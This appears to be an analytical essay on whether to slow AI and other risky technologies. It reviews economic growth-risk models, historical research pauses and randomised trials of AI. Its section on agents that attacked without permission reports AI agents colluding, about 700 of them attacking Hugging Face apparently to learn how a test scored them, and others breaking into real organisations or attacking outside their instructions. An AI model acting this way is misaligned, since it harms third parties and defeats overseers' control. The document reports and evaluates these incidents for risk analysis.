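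A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), recommends Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to executives with the lesson that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly deny that they are arguing against regulating dangerous technology. Faster growth reduces risk in their model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner. They say that Andreessen's manifesto might be read as opposing such sacrifices for safety altogether, and that their paper provides no reason to agree.

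The argument is even weaker for step risk. If doubling the pace of research doubles the yearly hazard, total step risk stays the same. But if it quadruples the yearly hazard, for instance because researchers who rush make more mistakes, the total doubles.

This can make an intermediate speed the safest. In the first section's invented example, development took 18 months, with a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month and a total step risk of 0.2. If the total step risk rises in proportion to speed, the safest pace is about two-thirds of the original, so development takes 27 months. The probability of catastrophe then falls from about 25 percent to 24 percent. Going much slower would raise the probability again, because the state risk would have more time to build up.

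Here, too, faster growth can lower the total step risk once society has started sacrificing consumption for safety, even if it would otherwise have raised that risk, because people respond to the higher hazard by sacrificing more. This works best when one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses protects people from every biology lab in the area, while each lab needs its own protective equipment. AI companies probably need both kinds of protection, since a better alignment method could help with many models but they still have to test each model separately.

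In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise that most earlier models treat stagnation as perfectly safe. In Jones's model, for example, people face extinction only if society uses AI. According to a passage that 2PM quotes, the safest growth rate is positive whenever there is any state risk, although step risk can keep that rate finite. Above that rate, faster growth again increases both consumption and danger. The result rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy for technology as a whole, but it doesn't show that AI is currently advancing too slowly.

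### Clancy's year without science

Clancy, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses forecasts of a specific danger. He expects advances in biology to let terrorists and other small groups design viruses deadlier than natural ones. He imagines stopping all science for one year to test whether science is still worth speeding up. Cures and higher incomes then arrive later, but so do the engineered viruses. If people would be better off with the pause, faster science does more harm than good.

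In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the new dangers could never end civilisation, they would have to kill about 0.15 percent of the population every year, or 12 million out of 8 billion people, to outweigh that benefit.

Clancy takes his risk estimates from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, and the others were experts on the risks. They debated in groups and could revise their answers, often after dozens of hours of work. The next table shows their median final forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years.

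| Probability that this happens by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

From these and other answers, Clancy calculates that the experts expect about 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters do. Even the experts' figure is well below the level at which science would do more harm than good, as long as civilisation survives.

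The experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of 140 on the yearly risk of extinction, enough to change whether faster science is worthwhile. In one version of the model, the experts' forecasts make faster science a mistake for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth enormously more than that for the risk to outweigh the cures and higher incomes. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, so he is fairly positive about faster science. But someone who takes the impersonal view would easily value the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, and would have to be quite confident in the superforecasters to agree with him.

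The experts put almost 7 percentage points of the pandemic risk in the two decades after 2030 and only about 2 in the following five decades. If they expect the danger to fall because science produces better defences, faster science could shorten the dangerous period, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If they expect it to fall for some other reason, faster science would mainly make the danger arrive sooner.

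Clancy leaves out the risks from AI, partly because companies outside universities drive its progress. He does consider that advanced AI might one day remove the threat of engineered viruses. In that case, speeding up biology would be a mistake if it let terrorists make such viruses before AI could protect against them. We therefore can't use his results to decide whether to slow AI, but they suggest that the best speed for one field depends on the speed of others.

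### Learning about harm

Other economists study how fast to adopt a technology when nobody knows how harmful it is. An example with invented numbers shows why the source of the evidence matters. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe, with a gain of 100, or harmful, with a permanent loss of 200. Adopting it everywhere today has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50. If researchers can find out which it is within a year, and the delay reduces the gain from 100 to 90, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 = 45.

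Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is about this kind of learning by waiting. According to Jones's summary of an earlier version, delaying adoption can be best when a technology has large benefits and large costs that can't be fully reversed. Waiting preserves the choice of whether to adopt the technology, which immediate adoption may remove.

But if people can discover the harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. If they try it on 5 percent of users first, a harmful technology causes a loss of 10 instead of 200, and the trial is worth about 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 40. *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2025) studies this kind of learning and favours using AI earlier, so that problems appear while people can still correct them.

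Gans's reasoning fits harms such as bad medical advice, which show up in a few cases first, but not the loss of control over a superintelligence, where even a small trial might cause the full loss. In the example, the trial would then be worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 200 = −55, and society should leave the technology alone until it finds a safer way to learn about it.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. *Technology Speed Limits*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the pace of adoption that changes as evidence comes in. According to Gan, the paper shows that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the dangers. A regulator confident that harms would appear early and be mild could do better with a looser rule.

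Much of the disagreement between these models comes from their assumptions about what happens when people slow down, such as whether people become safer, learn something or just stay exposed to existing dangers for longer.

| Model | Key assumption | Verdict on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Not using AI is safe, and extra consumption loses value quickly (γ of 2 or more) | Use AI for a few years if the risk is 1% a year, and not at all if it is 2% |
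| Growiec and Prettner | AI takes over, and wellbeing from consumption has a ceiling | Pay heavily for safety first, and perhaps don't build it |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state risk | Richer societies buy enough safety | Speed up technology as a whole |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, state and step risk | Rushed advances are more dangerous | Keep growing, but not at unlimited speed |
| Clancy, superforecasters' estimates | Extinction from engineered viruses is very unlikely | Speed up science |
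| Clancy, experts' estimates | The future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare | Don't speed up science |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Waiting reveals harms that are hard to reverse | Adopt slowly |
| Gans | Use reveals harms that people can still correct | Adopt sooner |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The regulator doesn't know how evidence will arrive | Set a speed limit and adjust it |

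## Past predictions and past decisions to slow research

Economic models need assumptions about how people respond to a dangerous technology. History provides some evidence of how people have responded, and of how often warnings proved correct.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Optimists often point out that earlier pessimists were wrong, and they often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because the population was growing faster than the food supply. That didn't happen. The economist Julian Simon thought people would find more of whatever became scarce, or find a substitute, and in 1980 he got Ehrlich to bet on it.

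Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more than $1,000 in total ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

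In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) checked whether Simon would have won at other times. They used metal prices from 1900 to 2007 to repeat the bet for every ten-year period. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 percent across all of them. He would also have won 59 percent of bets lasting 25 years. The 1980s were one of the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich, so Simon's timing was probably lucky.

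This is weaker support for Ehrlich than it looks. The 98 periods overlap, so a single boom in metal prices counts many times, and the data contain only about ten separate decades. The average gain is also misleading, because a price that halves in one decade and doubles in the next ends up where it started but has an average gain of 25 percent. Kiel and colleagues quote an earlier analysis in which Simon would have won a bet on the whole century and bets on five of its ten decades. They also point out that metal prices depend on recessions, cartels and speculation as well as scarcity.

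One bet therefore shouldn't change anybody's mind much. Suppose someone thinks metals are equally likely to be getting scarcer or more plentiful, and that whoever is right wins a ten-year bet 60 percent of the time. Simon's win then raises their confidence in him only from 50 percent to 60 percent. The result also depends on what the bet is about. Ehrlich and a colleague later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon would have lost on 11 of them. He refused because he cared about how well people lived, which these trends measured only indirectly.

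Ehrlich's failed forecast of famine is better evidence against him than the bet is, but even the forecast is weak evidence about AI. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to open new mines or use another metal. No price rises in the same way when an AI system becomes more dangerous. Some warnings also turn out false because people act on them. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, and the layer has begun to recover. A tally of failed predictions of disaster that ignored why each one failed would include this warning as a mistake. The errors of past pessimists are a good reason to ask today's pessimists for a mechanism and evidence, but not to dismiss them.

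### Genetic engineering and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

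As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safety measures matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The moratorium had lasted seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experiments continued without a serious accident.

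The moratorium did little harm. Scientists got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, only three years after Asilomar. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it because he thought the dangers were imaginary. He may be right about the dangers, but the signatories couldn't have known that in 1974, and it was worth delaying the work a few months to find out more. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop for a short time when they expect to start again soon, but much weaker evidence about a pause that might last for decades.

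### Viruses that spread more easily

Some gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. In 2011, two teams made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for work it expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious through the air. This initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky projects one at a time.

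Researchers complained that the pause kept them from adapting the MERS virus to mice, which they needed for testing vaccines. This suggests that the pause was too broad at first. Its benefit is much harder to estimate, because nobody can tell whether one of the halted projects would have caused an outbreak. The pause also applied only to federal funding, so laboratories in other countries could continue.

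The government restricted gain-of-function research again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous work of this kind until they had a new policy. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the United States also barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Biologists never agreed that gain-of-function work should stop, but the government could slow it because it funded much of the work.

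### Edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment as reckless, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2019 article in *Nature*, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on making genetically edited children. They suggested that countries start with a pause of about five years.

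No global moratorium followed, but many countries already had laws against heritable genome editing. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it and none explicitly allowed it. No other team announced an edited baby in the five years after the *Nature* article. This restraint has probably done little harm, since most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

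Restraint has been easier because few people could make money from gene-edited babies, but that may be changing. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and they use right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed versions of these molecules. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to stop it.

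In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned about this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life* and published their evidence in a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Some of them were giving up their own goal of creating mirror cells. Kate Adamala had been one of four leaders of a mirror-cell project with a grant from the US National Science Foundation, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column from May 2026. The foundation had awarded $4 million for such work as recently as 2019.

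There is no formal moratorium on mirror life, although Mint says that "the moratorium has held." In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) reported in February that several American funders had refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life, and that a UNESCO committee had recommended a global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told him he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't declared one. By October, after a meeting in Singapore, there was still no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions didn't cover private research.

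The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to build a mirror bacterium, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards one. Both statements can be true if the WHO is counting work on components, such as enzymes that copy mirror DNA.

People would lose little by not building mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that their clearest use would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without them. People would lose more by also giving up the steps that lead to them. For example, a mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins, could make such medicines cheaper but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would prefer that nobody built a mirror ribosome, though he could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell.

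Much of the danger from mirror bacteria is still extrapolated. Ireland describes Fady's proposal to test whether immune systems would detect them, using experiments that don't bring anyone closer to making them. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports this kind of learning by waiting. Waiting for an accident would be much worse. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports RAND's view that containment may be impossible as soon as the first mirror organism exists.

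Mirror life is an encouraging example of restraint, but almost two years is a short test. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which RAND published in November, scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, so nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now even if they had kept trying. Some of the scientists who gave the warning also doubt that their example will be enough. They have written in Think Global Health that governments must turn scientific self-restraint into lasting policy.

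### The deaths that restraint may have caused

Optimists often cite nuclear power as an example of caution that killed people. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, 2013) estimates that reactors prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. On that estimate, building more reactors could have prevented many more deaths.

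How many more deaths reactors could have prevented is very uncertain. Peter Lang (2017) assumed that reactors would have kept getting cheaper as they did in the 1960s, and estimated that this could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a rough estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 lives lost a year in the countries that held back, or 50,000 to 500,000 over half a century. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected to Kharecha and Hansen's estimate because countries without reactors could also have saved energy or built renewables. This objection is fair for the future but weaker for the 1970s, when solar panels were extremely expensive.

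Germany offers a clearer test because it closed reactors that were already running. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, 2019) estimates that the closures after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. It found that this harm far outweighed any plausible benefit from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, so the optimists seem right in this case.

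The case of Golden Rice is less clear. Scientists modified this rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. The inventors published their work in 2000. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow the rice commercially, but a Philippine court withdrew that permission in 2024. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, 2014) estimated that a decade of delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India.

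That figure is based on the assumption that the rice was ready from the start, but the first version contained so little beta-carotene that researchers replaced it in 2005 with one that had up to 23 times as much. The anthropologists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover blame much of the later delay on disappointing yields in field trials, not on activists. Supporters of the rice can answer that strict rules slowed those trials. So opposition probably led to deaths, but fewer than the headline number.

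Vaccine challenge trials are a third example. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner. The group's estimates of the lives at stake vary widely, from "many thousands" to between 100,000 and a million.

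AI Impacts gives a plausible reason for such mistakes. People blame regulators who approve something that goes wrong, but rarely notice what regulators wrongly block. An AI regulator would probably have the same incentives, because the people an earlier treatment would have saved would not know to complain about the delay.

### Two collections of cases

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people have abandoned or delayed surprisingly many technologies that seemed inevitable at the time. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas also has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need much more analysis.

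The second collection is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. The researchers look for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. They find these cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading. By October 2023, they had investigated only three: nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate). They listed about a dozen others as plausible.

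Some of the cases may not be restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol also held far more energy than the batteries of the time. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. AI Impacts has a similar doubt about its own cases. Society would have gained a lot from more reactors or earlier vaccines, but the companies that had to act might have gained much less, so they may not have been very tempted.

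A bigger problem is that both collections start from cases in which people held back, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds. A total of 160 successes would be a rate of 80 percent if people had seriously considered stopping 200 technologies, but only 8 percent if they had considered stopping 2,000. A fair sample would also need to include failures, such as the hydrogen bomb, which the United States built even though a committee of its scientific advisers opposed it.

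Maas replies that the record is also biased the other way, because people remember the weapons countries built and forget the ones they didn't. That is probably true, but nobody knows which bias is larger. The collections still refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful and possible, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to do so.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

Mint lists five conditions that made restraint hold for mirror life. Researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into it, the field was small, no country's standing depended on developing it first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. The column says AI meets none of these conditions. It also suggests that restraint might have failed if any one of them had been missing, but a single case can't show that. Comparing several cases, as this table does, is more useful,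 although the table's judgments are rough.

| Research | Few actors | Weak commercial demand | Visible activity | Agreement among researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Mostly through publication | Broad, for a short pause |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Fairly few | Yes | Through grant applications | No |
| Edited babies | No | Yes, until recently | Hard to see before a birth | Broad, for now |
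| Mirror life | Yes | Yes | Partly | On the organism, but not its components |
| Nuclear power | Few builders | No | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI | Few companies, but in rival countries | No | Data centres, but not always their use | No |

Thousands of people do AI research, but only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. Mint calls the AI community too large to coordinate, but that depends on whether one counts all the researchers or only these companies. The companies could agree on a pause more easily than every genetics laboratory in the world could in 1974. The main obstacle is that they compete with one another, and so do their governments.

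*Weak commercial demand.* Demand for AI is strong, so it clearly fails this condition. Maas notes that restraint has been easier when a technology needed years of work before it could earn anything. An unfinished mirror bacterium is worth almost nothing, while companies can sell each new AI model on the way to superintelligence. The restraint on recombinant DNA research may have been lucky in its timing, since Genentech, one of the first companies to exploit the technology, was founded a year after Asilomar.

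AI development may be harder to monitor than gene editing. Scientists usually publish their work because their careers depend on it, and He Jiankui revealed his own gene-editing experiment, but an AI company can profit from a model without explaining how it works. Scher and colleagues point out in their treaty proposal that large data centres are easy to find. However, AI Impacts warns that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the computers.

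*Agreement among researchers.* This condition is partly met, and that could change quickly. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their work is, and Mint notes that the founders of AI companies kept going when other experts called for a pause in 2023. A few months after the column appeared, however, Amodei himself asked for a slower pace. Agreement can also break down. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

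Governments can slow research or construction without agreement among researchers, as they did by stopping funding for gain-of-function research and by controlling permission to build nuclear plants. Withholding grants wouldn't slow frontier AI much, because private money pays for most of it, but governments could require permission to train large models, as they do for reactors. These cases suggest that legal limits on AI are more promising than voluntary ones, provided that the countries with leading AI companies adopt them together.

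Restraint may have to work better for AI than it ever has before. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds fewer reduces its risk even if its neighbours carry on. A single sufficiently powerful AI system, by contrast, might endanger everyone. By Maas's count, countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, which is a good record for an ordinary danger. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, restraint would fail if even one country built it.

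## What trials and field observations of AI show

Earlier technologies are an uncertain guide to AI, but researchers can observe AI directly. Randomised trials are the best way to do this. Chance decides who uses the AI, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Researchers have run such trials on some of AI's benefits and on at least one of its dangers.

### Reading mammograms

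The MASAI trial in Sweden included nearly 106,000 women attending breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. That is about one extra cancer for every 700 women screened. The radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, and false alarms didn't rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for the first 80,033 women, when the rates were 6.1 and 5.1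 per 1,000, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some tumours would never have harmed them. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer between screenings, since radiologists missed some of those cancers. In the latest results, the AI group had 12 percent fewer of them. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial's main aim was to check that AI support was not clearly worse, and it met that aim. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all the cancers, by 6.7 percentage points, and most of the extra ones were small tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The benefit is probably real, but only many more years of follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

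### A drug designed with AI

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a drug target and to design the molecule, rentosertib. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks.

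The trial's main purpose was to test safety. About 71 percent of patients on the placebo had at least one adverse event, compared with 72 to 83 percent of those on the drug, depending on the dose. Xu and colleagues also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20.

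The result is promising, but the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference at between −10 and 250 millilitres, so the drug may have had no effect on breathing. The trial also compared rentosertib only with a placebo, so even if the drug works, the trial doesn't show that AI designs better drugs than chemists do.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

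Many people worry that AI could teach beginners to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

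The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three of these core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent of people grew the cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase.

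AI helped people much more in an experiment done entirely on computers than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Laboratory work also required practical skill, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

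The laboratory result is weak evidence that AI is safe, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. A null result therefore had a 64 percent chance of occurring if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95 percent chance if it made no difference. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower their confidence in the doubling only from 50 percent to about 40. The trial is better evidence against larger effects. Someone who had thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should lower their confidence in the tripling from 50 percent to about 22.

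The trial also ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. A null result on older models gives researchers a baseline, and it shows that a model's high scores on biology tests don't automatically mean it can turn beginners into virologists. It can't establish a limit on what newer models make possible, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and might therefore gain more from its help.

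### What happens when programmers use AI

Outside of trials, researchers have learned most about AI's benefits from programmers, whose work leaves detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

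The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer produced 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the output of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46 percent. Two other methods gave increases of 14 and 18 percent, neither of which clearly differs from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

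As developers produced more code, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality probably didn't collapse. But He and colleagues didn't measure what the added code was worth, and they chose an unusually favourable company, which let its staff use as much AI as they wanted.

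Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that writing code was never the main constraint on software, since someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that doubling the amount of code doubles the benefits.

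### Mathematics and enzymes

In autumn 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open mathematical questions, according to a column in Mint by the economist Raghuram Rajan. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, many of which include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

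A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, and anyone can run it without having to trust OpenAI. But mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, and only they can judge whether the answer matters. The 722 manuscripts are therefore a bit like the programmers' pull requests. They show that AI can produce a great deal of difficult work, but counting them doesn't measure how much of it is valuable.

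AI's contribution is harder to judge in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may be important either way, but it is poor evidence of what Claude could have found by itself.

### Agents that attacked without permission

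Researchers can't ethically run a trial to see whether AI causes a catastrophe, so the field evidence of danger comes mostly from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test scored the agents.

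Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Other developers have had milder incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September that OpenAI's Astra carried out an attack outside its instructions in 29 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6 percent for an earlier model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's protective filters, so the public version of Astra would probably behave better.

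These incidents refute the claim that AI agents attack only when told to. They don't show how often agents do it, because we would need to know how many similar runs went as planned. An optimist can fairly say that some of the trouble came from ordinary mistakes, such as connecting a test to real computers, which companies can fix without slowing their research. But better isolation only contains the agents, and doesn't make them more likely to stay within their instructions.

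The lack of serious harm is only mildly reassuring, because several of the incidents happened during tests and the agents' abilities were still limited. The incidents are evidence of what agents try to do, but they can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, because the damage depends on what future agents will be able to do.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

If models are improving quickly, there is less time to learn from such incidents. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

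METR's most important public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, although people still direct most of the work.

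This was more than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make its current progress look faster.

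Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable motive, though the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR has some independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that companies give it free use of their models.

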